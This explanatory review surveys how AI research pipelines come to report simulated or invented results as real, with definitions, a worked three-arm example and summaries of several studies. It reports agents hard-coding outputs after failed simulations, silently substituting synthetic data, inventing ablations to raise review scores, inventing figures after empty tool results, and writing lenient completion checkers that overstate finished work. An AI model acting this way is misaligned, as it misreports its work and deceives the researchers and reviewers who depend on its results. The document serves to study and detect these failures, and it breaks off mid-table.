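# Simulated and real results in autonomous research pipelines: labelling, tracing and audit

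## What makes a result real, simulated or fabricated

An autonomous research pipeline is a system of AI agents and tools that plans experiments, runs them, analyses the output and writes the report. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next action, such as searching the literature, writing code or starting a run. Machine learning suits these pipelines because its experiments run entirely on a computer. Papers written by the pipelines have begun to reach human reviewers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop of a large machine learning conference. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

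Each number in a paper from an autonomous research pipeline may come from the experiment that the text describes, from code that stood in for the experiment, or from no experiment at all. Agents do report simulated values as real. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) cites a study in which agents generated synthetic data in 55.6% of the runs where the available data was insufficient for the task, even though they could have reported that the run had failed.

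### From plan to paper

Most pipelines divide the work into stages and pass files from one stage to the next. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a named record for each level of a project. Planning produces DOMAIN.md, which lists the field's papers, datasets and standard software, and IDEA.md, which fixes the baselines, the dataset, the main metric and the target outcome before any result exists. A third file, .hypothesis_map.json, holds every hypothesis with its status and the experiment that tested it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used a similar chain of files in its six-agent pipeline. The chain ran from idea.md to hypotheses_suite.json, then to plan.md and agent.md, which gave the coding agent its instructions.

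At the data stage, the agents find, load and inspect the datasets named in the plan. Some pipelines make this a separate phase. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), an agent inventories the samples and checks their quality, and the next phase cannot begin until a written file exists on disk and has passed an independent review. A check that must pass before the pipeline can continue is called a gate. Mistakes at the data stage do not always stop a run. Trehan and Chopra saw their coding agent load the usual "Prompt" and "Response" columns from a dataset despite instructions to handle its fields differently.

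The coding agent then writes and runs the experiment, and saves code, logs, figures and a structured results file (results.json in PaperClaw). At the analysis stage, PaperClaw turns that file into a short report.md with a verdict (supported, partially supported, refuted or inconclusive) and copies the verdict into the hypothesis map. The AI Scientist takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal after each experiment. At the writing stage, it uses those notes and the plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section. PaperClaw writes paper.tex from the idea file and the findings in the hypothesis map.

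Review comes last. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer writes five reviews of the finished paper and a summary decision. PaperClaw uses a program without a language model to check for excess pages, undefined citations, and missing figures or sections. This check would not catch a wrong number in a well-formed table.

Formal rules for a pipeline's files cannot by themselves show that a result is real. The pipeline in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) has 23 stages, each with a contract that lists the fields it needs, the fields it must deliver and the criteria for accepting them. Such a contract can catch a missing accuracy figure but not, by itself, a random one, since a random number between 0 and 1 has the same type and range as a measured accuracy. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns that because each stage's output becomes the next stage's input, later stages can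 turn an unsupported claim into a plausible manuscript. Trehan and Chopra traced some of their own system's false reports of success to this structure, because the agents that judged the experiments relied on report files and did not examine the raw logs.

### Five kinds of result

In an invented project, a pipeline compares three methods of prompting a language model, on 200 test items each. Each method is an arm of the experiment, meaning one of the conditions it compares. The pipeline runs the baseline arm, which gets 104 items right (52%), and the new method, which gets 116 right (58%). The third arm is a rival method from another group, but the service that hosts it times out. The script's fallback code then draws 200 random outcomes, each as likely to be right as wrong, and 98 of them come out right (49%). All three numbers go into the results file in the same format.

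A result is real if a person or program obtained it by carrying out the procedure the claim describes, on the data or system the claim names. The 104 is a real result for the claim that the baseline answered 52% of these items correctly. It may still be weak evidence for a broader claim. If each arm has its own 200 items, the six-point gap between the baseline and the new method has a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could easily produce it.

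A simulated result comes from a model or random generator that stands in for the procedure, data or system in the claim. The 98 is a simulated result for the rival method, and it looks ordinary because a mediocre method might score about the same. A fair coin gives between 86 and 114 right answers in about 95% of such draws. It gives fewer than the new method's 116 in more than 98% of them, so the fallback would almost always make the new method look better.

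A placeholder is a value or file that someone inserts so that code will run, with no claim that it represents anything. If the agent writes 0.50 into all three slots of the results file to check that the plotting script works, those values are placeholders.

Fabrication means reporting a value as a finding when no relevant procedure produced it. If the paper's table gives the rival method an accuracy of 49% that no such procedure produced, that result is fabricated. It would also be fabricated if the writing agent had found the slot empty and typed in 49% itself.

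Misattribution means attributing a real value to the wrong experiment, arm, metric or run. For example, a paper might give 58% as the baseline's accuracy when that figure came from a different arm or run.

Simulated results and placeholders differ from real results in their origin. Fabrication and misattribution happen only when somebody reports a value, so the 98 does no harm in a log that properly labels it as simulated. None of the definitions depends on an intention to deceive, which would be hard to establish for an agent and makes no difference to the reader of the table. Misattribution and fabrication do need different remedies. An editor can correct the misattributed 58% from the project's records, but the rival's 49% has no correct source, so somebody must run the rival method or remove the row.

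### The same output under different claims

Results are defined as real or simulated relative to a claim, so one output can be real for one claim and simulated for another. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes a pipeline whose experiments are simulations. Its agents run MOOSE, a physics program, to calculate how the internal structure of a material develops, and they store each run's input file, machine, running time and exit code in record.json. The output of a completed run is a real result for a claim about the simulated model, but a simulated result for a claim about a piece of metal. Only a measurement on the metal would give a real result for the second claim.

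Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, show how little separates a simulated result from a fabricated one. They used ChatGPT's data analysis tool to generate data for a superconducting qubit, a circuit used in several quantum computing projects. The physics of the circuit is textbook material, and the tool can write and run code that solves the equations. Output in the terms of the theory, as the probability that the circuit is in one state or another, is an honest model calculation. Frolov and Kravchenko also asked for the output in the form that laboratory equipment delivers, as the amplitude and phase of a microwave signal, and had the tool add noise and sudden jumps. Anyone who published that version as a measurement would be fabricating data, although the underlying equations are the same. Frolov and Kravchenko's own plots are real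 results, because their article's claim is about what a consumer chatbot can produce.

They also altered a real measurement by having the tool add a peak, in a strip several pixels wide, to electrical data from a nanowire. The added peak made an unremarkable dataset suggest a major discovery. A single label for that file would be wrong for part of it, which is a reason to label individual values as well as files.

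A synthetic dataset is legitimate when researchers state that it is the test set. Suppose they generate 1,000 customer records, plant errors in them and report that their method finds 90% of the errors. That is a real result about the method's performance on those records. If they present it as a result about a bank's actual customers, it is a simulated result. Frolov and Kravchenko list good reasons for using synthetic data, such as when real data are scarce, sensitive or too difficult to collect, but they add that the synthetic data must reproduce the statistical properties that matter. Medical researchers, for instance, use such data to make up for underrepresented groups in a dataset.

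The problem they describe is synthetic data that someone presents as the outcome of an actual experiment, study or numerical simulation. The list includes simulations because their results can be fabricated too. If a language model writes plausible output for a MOOSE run that never took place, the figures are fabricated, even when the claim they support is only about the simulated model.

PaperClaw has a simulated mode, in which the language model "narrates plausible, mixed results" and no experiment code runs, and an executed mode, in which a coding agent runs code on the real datasets. Ye and colleagues offer the simulated mode for demonstrations and for developing ideas, with prompts that forbid fabrication, and it is unobjectionable for those purposes. But both modes use the same interface, and the rest of the loop runs unchanged with either. Each result therefore has to be labelled with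 its mode, or a later stage could mistake a narrated number for a measured one.

### Where simulation belongs

Much ordinary research needs simulated values. The simplest use is debugging, where a programmer runs code on an input whose correct output is known. For example, a scoring script given the 98 random successes should return 49%, and any other result would reveal a fault in the script. Trehan and Chopra instructed their coding agent to add tests at several scales before a full run. They also saw the agent fall back on a "sample" or "test" mode when the full task proved difficult, and failures followed later in the pipeline.

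A pilot run tests the whole procedure before the main experiment, on generated data or a small part of the real data. The agents in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* first run the full analysis on a fixed 10% sample of the data in the region of interest and compare the outcome with what they expected. A human then decides whether they may proceed to the full dataset. The pilot's numbers are real results for the 10% sample, but leaving one in the final text as a result for the full dataset would be a misattribution.

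Power calculations estimate how likely a planned experiment is to detect an effect of a given size. Suppose that the planner of the three-arm project had guessed beforehand that the baseline's true accuracy was 52% and the new method's 58%. A script can draw thousands of imaginary experiments at those rates, with 200 separate items per arm, and count how often a standard test at the 5% level finds a difference. It does so in a little over one experiment in five. For a detection rate of 80%, the usual approximation gives the number of items per arm as

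n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.06² ≈ 1,074,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% target. Every outcome in those imaginary experiments is random, and the calculation is sound all the same, because its claim concerns the design of the experiment.

When a study's subject is a model, the simulation is the experiment. This is true of AutoMOOSE's work, and of a statistician's trial of a new estimator on generated data whose true value is known. Even the fallback's draw could have been reported legitimately in the invented paper. If every test item had two possible answers, a row labelled "random guessing" with 49% would be a fair chance baseline.

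### Provenance

A result's values seldom reveal whether it is real, simulated or fabricated. Frolov and Kravchenko recorded the idle noise of a common laboratory amplifier and asked for a new signal with the same mix of frequencies. The synthetic noise had a frequency spectrum identical to the original's. The important difference between the rival's 98 and the baseline's 104 is how each was produced. The record of which inputs, code, tools and agents produced a result is its provenance.

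The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* standard (2013) provides a general vocabulary for such records, with three basic elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, dataset or chart. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

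W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the vocabulary with a newspaper chart of crime figures. A blogger who suspects an error in the chart looks up its provenance. She finds that one activity combined a government dataset with a list of regions, that another drew the chart from the combined data, and that a man named Derek was responsible for both on behalf of a chart company. From this she can see which steps to check and whom to ask.

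The invented project fits the same scheme.

| Result (entity) | Activity that generated it | Entities the activity used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 104 of 200 | Evaluation run | Test items, baseline prompt | Coding agent |
| New method, 116 of 200 | Evaluation run | Test items, new prompt | Coding agent |
| Rival method, 98 of 200 | Random draw after a time-out | Test items, fallback script | Coding agent |

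The difference is in the second column. The third column could mislead readers because the record correctly lists the test items as used, since the rival's script had opened their file before the service failed. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from it. Likewise, the 98 does not derive from the test items. PROV therefore treats derivation as a separate relation, which the record must state explicitly. The record can also include the plan that an agent meant to follow, so that an auditor can compare the 200 intended calls to the rival method with what took place.

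A provenance record is still only someone's account of what happened. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, PROV captures provenance as asserted, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid. If the coding agent keeps the record and enters the random draw as an evaluation run, the entry will be valid PROV even though it is false.

Published code also cannot replace a record of the run. The project's script contains both the call to the rival's service and the fallback, and only an execution trace shows which one produced the 98. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% release their code, while 38% release execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

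## How a simulated result comes to be reported as real

Anyone who reads the script in the invented project can see that the rival method's 98 correct answers might have come from a random number generator, but a reader of the finished paper cannot. The result passes from the script through a results file, a table, a summary and a draft, and the fact that it is simulated can be lost at each step. Researchers have documented the start and end of this process in working systems, but the account of the middle, where a pipeline merges and summarises its results, relies more on inference.

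### Substitutes for failed and slow steps

The part of the script that tests the rival method might contain these lines:

```python
try:
    correct = ask_rival(item)
except TimeoutError:
    correct = random.random() < 0.5
```

The first two lines send a test item to the rival method and store whether its answer was right. If the service does not reply in time, the last line stores a random outcome instead. The variable `correct` holds true or false in both cases, and nothing records which line set it. Code that replaces a failed step with substitute output without reporting the failure is called a silent fallback. Fallbacks can keep a long job from crashing over one bad item, but here the service was down and the fallback stored 200 random outcomes.

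Coding agents have produced substitutes of this kind in physics. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 published papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and deliver the papers' numerical results as CSV files. The instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs, meaning values typed into the program instead of computed by it. In several tasks the agents broke this rule, following the same sequence. An agent first wrote plausible simulation code, which crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of tracking down the cause, it filled the output files using simplified formulas, hard-coded values or curves fitted by hand. The files then met the format requirements.

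One of these tasks called for the density matrix renormalisation group, a method that approximates the state of a chain of quantum particles by sweeping along the chain and improving the approximation with each pass. The agent's code had all the expected parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew exponential decay curves with constants the agent had hard-coded. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

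The agents had many failures to cover up. Each task had 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of 13 minutes to six hours, and agents often ran out of memory because they built full matrices when the problem needed sparse ones. In an electrodynamics task, the scripts finished without an error but produced no output. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never reasoned back from such an anomaly to its cause. The models were GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5.

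A pipeline can replace the data it was given even when nothing has failed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source pipelines, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, on a classification task they had invented. They supplied the data and a script to load it. They had flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items without telling the systems, so a method that had learned the true rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that test data had leaked into training. They found no such leak in 20 runs of each system, but both systems had sometimes replaced the data.

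| System and run | What the system did | Ceiling on the supplied data | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, run 11 | Created a synthetic dataset | 70% | 66.00% |
| Agent Laboratory, run 16 | Used a subset of the data | 70% | 71.00% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 3 | Subsampled or synthesised data | 80% | 80.30% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 7 | Subsampled or synthesised data | 80% | 100% |
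| The AI Scientist v2, run 8 | Subsampled or synthesised data | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 11 | Subsampled or synthesised data | 70% | 97.48% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 13 | Subsampled or synthesised data | 70% | 100% |

In run 11, Agent Laboratory logged faster training or prototyping as its reason for using a synthetic dataset. The paper from that run did not disclose it, and the paper from run 16 did not disclose the subset. The AI Scientist's papers disclosed such changes in some cases but not others. A score of 100% stands out to anyone who knows the ceiling, but a normal reader would not know it. The 66% looks ordinary even to a reader who knows the ceiling. Both systems ran on their default models, except that Luo and colleagues replaced The AI Scientist's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

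An agent may also fill a gap because a tool returned nothing. The best evidence comes from agents that do work other than research. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that agents query over the internet, and found that a service often returns a success code and an empty table when it cannot interpret a query. In one database of people, a search for the seniority level "vp" found 28,417 records, while the same search with "vice_president" found none and gave no error. The agent therefore has no direct way to tell a failed query from a true absence of records.

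Li and colleagues followed 94 exchanges that ended on an empty tool response. The agents tried a different value in 11 of them, but never recovered any records. In 41% of the 94, they told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% they invented a figure. One agent answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", although the tool had returned no data. A single model gave eight of the invented figures, so the 12% rate is not typical of all the models. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway carried the queries.

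They also saw agents quietly change the question. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the agents searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, because the documentation mentioned only "used" and "new". The search returned 21 plausible rows of the wrong cars. A count taken from those rows would be a misattribution in a research paper.

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) documents invented records as well as invented figures from a flight-search agent at the company where Hoang works. In one version of the system, the language model receives the search results as text and retypes the relevant rows at each turn of the conversation. In one run, the search never started, but when asked for flights under 10,800 points, the model returned two, at 10,000 and 9,500 points. Neither existed in the data. The correct answer was 27 flights, all at 7,500 points. The two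 invented rows formed a valid table, and the model kept filtering them for five more turns.

In the 1,306 turns Hoang checked, the model invented whole tables only when it had not received the one it needed. The system's instructions at first encouraged this, but after Hoang corrected them, the model still invented rows when a search returned nothing. A research agent whose dataset query returns nothing is in much the same position, though neither study tested one.

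### Output that passes as ordinary

The 98 now goes into the results file in the same format as the other arms' numbers. PRBench documents this step with substitute CSV files that had the required form. A complete set of files is weak evidence that the data are accurate. In PRBench, the best agent scored 92% for delivering everything the task required but only 21% for data accuracy.

Some pipelines treat the existence of output as a sign of success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. A coding agent writes a script, and the system runs it. If a results file appears, the system marks the code "Non-Buggy" and lets it continue. A script that stops with an error when a service times out would fail this test, but the three-arm project's script would pass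 because its fallback always produces a number. This is an inference from the design, and Miyai and colleagues do not report such a case.

In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, a run with only a placeholder reward signal produced an error of exactly zero, and their system announced that it had validated the hypothesis. In another, a training run completed 1% of its steps before it hit the computing service's limits. The coding agent treated the slowness as a bug and replaced the planned method with a simpler one. Any result from the simpler method would be misattributed if it were reported under the planned method's name.

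### Merging and summarising

Even if the coding agent had written "service timed out, random outcomes used" in a notes field of the rival's results file, the warning could have been lost when a script merged the three arms into one table. The other two files have no notes field, and a merge that keeps only the columns common to all three would drop the notes. This step is inferred from how such scripts commonly work, as none of the cases described so far includes a label that demonstrably disappeared in a merge.

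The closest measurements come from Hoang's flight tables, and they concern errors in rows rather than labels. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to filter and retype a table, 83% of its answers were fully correct with 5 rows and 6% with 100 rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave perfect answers up to 25 rows and got half of them right at 198. In one conversation, the model cut a 74-row result to 55 rows without saying so. When it was next asked for the afternoon flights, it worked from the shortened table and returned 45 rows instead of the correct 11. In 25 of 943 turns, the model changed an identifier, such as a flight number, in an otherwise real row. When a program filtered the stored records and sent them straight to the screen, all 93 runs of the same test were correct.

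A language model that merges results by retyping them could lose a label the same way it loses a row. Miyai and colleagues saw a related problem, copying errors, in research papers. They greatly reduced the number of these errors by having a program convert the results of some experiments into finished tables for the writing agent.

Summaries are another risk, because a full project log is usually too long for the model that writes the paper. Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent, for example, receives a short file for each experimental stage, with a description, the results and the locations of the figures. A warning about simulated data reaches the writing agent only if the summary includes it. In Agent Laboratory's run 11, the log contained the synthetic dataset and the reason for it, but the paper mentioned neither. Luo and colleagues do not trace where the information was lost. A summary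 may have left it out, or the writing agent may have received it and not used it.

An agent's working memory can also fail. As Trehan and Chopra's projects grew, their models lost track of earlier decisions and completed work. The coding agent made up training settings instead of looking them up in the plan. When writing up the work, the agent drew on recent files and neglected the earliest ones. Trehan and Chopra added a permanent settings file and had the coding agent write a log at the end of each session, though the files became hard to manage as they accumulated. They do not describe the loss of a simulation label, but a warning about simulated results written in the first week of a project could have been neglected in the same way.

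### Invention at the writing stage

Some false results first appear when the paper is being written. Jr. AI Scientist used Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, for programming and writing. Automated reviewers based on GPT-4o commented on the draft, and the writing agent then revised it. One comment was that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The writing agent could not run experiments at this stage. Miyai and colleagues report that it often invented ablation studies instead, and that the review score went up.

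Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies to stop the writing agent from inventing results. One was an explicit instruction for cases where a reviewer asks for an experiment or comparison without data behind it, ending "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS". The other was a structured summary of the real results, with a detailed description of each setting and its outcome. Even with the instruction, the agent tended to invent results unless it also had enough real ones to write about. Miyai and colleagues learned this while developing the system and did not run a controlled comparison, so their account does not show how much each remedy helped.

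The two remedies together did not end the problem. Miyai and colleagues chose three finished papers and checked them against the code and the result files. At least two described extra experiments that were never run. These inventions were in the ablations and analysis, where they are harder to notice than in the main results. The automated reviewers could not catch them because they saw only the manuscript. For one of the three projects, the team chose a paper with a review score of 6 over papers that scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims.

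In these cases, there was no simulated result to label. A pipeline that labels every simulated value at its source would also have to stop the writing agent from adding numbers that have no source.

### What the evidence says about causes

One explanation is that pipelines reward finished papers that have good results. Luo and colleagues tested part of this explanation on 20 projects with five candidate runs each. At first, the run that did best in training and validation also did best on the test set. They then reversed the test scores, so that the run with the worst training results had the best test score, and let each system choose again. Agent Laboratory chose the run with the best training results in 78.5% of trials before the change and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist never chose the run with the worst training results before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards.

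Such a preference would favour a run that scores 100% on data it generated itself. The experiment therefore helps to explain why a high-scoring substitute is kept, but not why the agent made it, because selection happens after the substitution. Selection is also a poor explanation for Agent Laboratory's run 11, since its log contains a mention of speed and its score was modest. Training may also have rewarded models for delivering complete files, but tests on finished models cannot show this.

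Qiu and colleagues propose instruction drift as an explanation: a rule given at the start of a long task loses its influence as the agent writes code, debugs it and produces output. This fits their cases, where the agents were told not to hard-code values and did so late in the work. They do not report testing the explanation, for example by repeating the ban just before the agent writes its output files. Hoang separated the effect of a table's size from that of its position in the conversation, and found that size had a strong effect and position had no detectable effect. This is evidence against a general decline over time, but the conversations were short and the errors were mostly missing rows, so it provides little evidence about whether a ban loses its influence in a project of many hours.

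A small pilot by Hoang suggests that an example can outweigh a rule even without a long delay. When the conversation already contained a ready-made answer, none of the model's five replies to a filter request were based on real data, despite a strengthened prohibition in the system's instructions. When the conversation instead contained a record of a real tool call, all five replies were based on real data. Hoang treats these few runs as a reason to run a proper experiment, not as a result.

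Missing information is the best-supported explanation for why agents invent results outright. The flight agent invented whole tables only when the table it needed was absent, and Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent invented less when it had enough real results. The two systems use different models, and in both the supply of real data mattered more than the instruction. Missing information explains the other cases poorly, because those agents had the information they needed and took a shortcut. The PRBench agents had just run into the errors in their own simulations, and Agent Laboratory had the real dataset and a script to load it.

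Deception would mean that an agent presented a substitute as real to mislead the reader. An undisclosed dataset could result from deception or from a poor summary, and the plain explanation in run 11's log seems inconsistent with an attempt to hide the substitution. Luo and colleagues tested for opportunism in another way. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one gave a lower score. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it gave the lower score. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both, though in 3 of 20 runs it reported only the measure with the higher score. Luo and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of deliberate misuse.

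That result concerns how older models chose a measure, so it cannot rule out deception about data. A direct test would give a writing agent a clear note that a result is simulated, and vary whether disclosing this would hurt the paper's chances. If the agent left the note out more often when disclosure would hurt, carelessness would be a poor explanation. The studies described here did not make that comparison. They can show that an agent replaced real data it had, or invented data it lacked, but not why it did not disclose this.

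### The nine-point lead

In the three-arm project, a simulated result can be reported as real without any agent intending to deceive. The coding agent writes a fallback to keep the script running, the merge keeps only the shared columns, and the summary lists three accuracies. From that summary, the writing agent naturally writes, "Our method reaches 58% accuracy, a nine-point improvement over the rival method." The 58% is real, but the rival method never answered a question. Its accuracy came from 200 simulated coin tosses, so the nine-point improvement is not a comparison between two methods.

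The false comparison, with a rival method that nobody ran, is also the paper's most impressive one. If each arm has its own 200 items, a one-sided test of whether the new method beats the baseline gives a p-value of about 0.11, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The same test against the rival's 49% gives about 0.04. An agent looking for a statistically significant result to put in the abstract will find only the false comparison.

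## How often research agents do this

Several studies have checked batches of papers written by research agents and reported failure rates from 1% to more than 80%. The rates differ mainly because the studies counted different kinds of failure. None of them counted how often agents reported simulated results as real, although each counted a kind of failure that overlaps with this.

### Masked failures and synthetic data

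In a widely quoted finding, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the coding-agent cases they inspected in *MLR-Bench*, a set of 201 research tasks taken from machine learning workshops. AI judges flagged possible problems, and people then checked the flags. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) reports that the case studies traced such results to execution errors, which the agents had masked with simulated output. The PRBench agents did much the same when their physics simulations crashed.

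Later papers, including one by Woo and colleagues, repeat MLR-Bench's 80% figure without saying how many cases it is based on. MLR-Bench tests the whole path from idea to paper on a fixed subset of ten tasks. If 80% means eight of those ten, a 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%. The category is also broad, because "invalidated" could include an experiment that ran but had a flaw that made its result meaningless.

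Woo and colleagues measured what kind of data each paper's experiments used, which is closer to measuring substitution. They compared three pipelines on the same ten tasks. Their own system, YouRA, keeps hypotheses, test outcomes and pointers to evidence in a permanent file. The other two were version 2 of The AI Scientist and MLR-Agent, the pipeline that comes with MLR-Bench. Each pipeline produced 30 papers, one per task with each of three Claude models.

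Two AI analysers, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5.4, independently examined each paper, its code and its result files. They labelled a paper Real if its experiments ran on real datasets, Synthetic if they ran on artificially generated data, and Fabricated if the paper reported values without any runnable experiment code. The table shows how many papers both analysers labelled Real.

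| Model | YouRA | The AI Scientist v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All three | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The analysers agreed on 85 of the 90 papers. All the papers not labelled Real were labelled Synthetic, except one by MLR-Agent, which was labelled Fabricated. The choice of model had no consistent effect. MLR-Agent had its best count with Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three models, but The AI Scientist had its worst with it.

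The comparison favours YouRA in some respects. Woo and colleagues built the system and ran the diagnostic themselves, and no person checked the labels. YouRA also contains a detector that looks for mock data and hard-coded results after each run and sends the code back for repair, so the diagnostic resembles a check that YouRA had already run on its own experiments. The three pipelines also had different tools. Woo and colleagues switched off several parts of YouRA in turn to see how its review scores changed, but did not report the data labels for those versions. It is therefore unclear from the 27 of 30 result which part of the design made the difference.

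The Synthetic label is also not a measure of honesty, because it covers papers that openly use generated data for a legitimate purpose, and a paper based on real data can still contain false claims. Woo and colleagues had four AI judges flag invented methods, faked results, bad citations and mathematical errors in the same 90 papers, and had people check a sample of the flags. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated 317 genuine flags for YouRA, 298 for The AI Scientist and 429 for MLR-Agent. YouRA used real data far more often than The AI Scientist, but the difference between their flag counts was not statistically significant.

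### Papers that disagree with their own files

Many false claims concern experiments that did run. Finding them requires comparing the paper with its code, logs and result files. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for 117 papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave three coding agents the same 13 computer science topics, with three attempts at each, so each agent wrote 39 papers. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Two members of the research team assessed each paper together, with AI-generated reviews to consult.

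Zhang and colleagues reported that 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's disagreed with the agent's own files. Fake references appeared in 8%, 36% and 72%, respectively, and one paper can have both problems.

Both categories are broader than they sound. A disagreement with the files can be a number that does not match the results file or the logs, a component that the paper describes but the code lacks, or a training setting that differs from the configuration. A paper with one wrong setting therefore counts the same as a paper with invented results. A fake reference can be a work that does not exist or a real one with incorrect bibliographic details.

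Some of the disagreements were serious. Kimi Code invented results or reported baselines that it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when its experiments failed. The agents' writing guidelines required every number to match the experiment results, and their experiment guidelines told them to record any step that could not run in a file called SKIPPED.md.

Kimi Code also planned the most work and spent the least time on it. It planned 13.2 experiments per attempt and took 4.1 hours, compared with 5.7 experiments and 6.8 hours for Codex. Overambitious plans may lead agents to invent results, though three agents are too few to test this. Codex had a cleaner record, but Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers underpowered, meaning the experiments were too limited to support much of a conclusion. Its 5% rate is also based on only 2 of 39 papers, so the true rate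 could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest benchmark and the one with the most recent models. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set conditions that each follow-up had to meet. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to run the experiments and write the new paper. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and relaunched the agents up to five times to review and improve their work. The instructions included the integrity rules, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

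Nine agents wrote 135 papers. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model behind one of the agents, judged each paper four times, together with its code and logs. A paper passed an integrity check if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable, and it failed overall if it failed any check. By this standard, 114 of the 135 papers (84%) failed.

| Model | Papers that passed every integrity check (of 15) | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers with false claims of completed work | Share of integrity checks passed |
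|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 54.4% |

Lee and colleagues also counted how many papers passed at least 90% of their integrity checks. Under this looser rule, GPT-6 Astra's count rose to 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's rose to 9 each. The other six agents still had none, so the strict rule does not explain why they failed on every paper. In total, 104 of the 135 papers would have failed under the looser rule.

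The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two papers, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3, presented hard-coded results as computed ones. A paper could have several of these problems.

None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete. To find out why, Lee and colleagues read the working logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two problem sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script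 instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A paper that relied on this report would overstate what had been tested, even if it contained no invented numbers.

If false claims came mainly from instruction drift, longer projects should contain more of them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the published judgments from Into the Unknown and found that papers from longer runs passed fewer integrity checks. The papers that passed every check took a median of 2.3 hours, against 9.2 hours for the others. But the relationship disappeared once they compared runs by the same agent and allowed for differences between the tasks, because the slower agents were also the less reliable ones. This is some evidence against drift as the main cause, though it cannot rule out drift within a run.

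Alfaqeeh and colleagues also broke the results down by type of check. The judge applied 2,376 integrity checks to the 135 papers, and 469 (20%) of the checks failed.

| What the check examined | Share of checks that failed |
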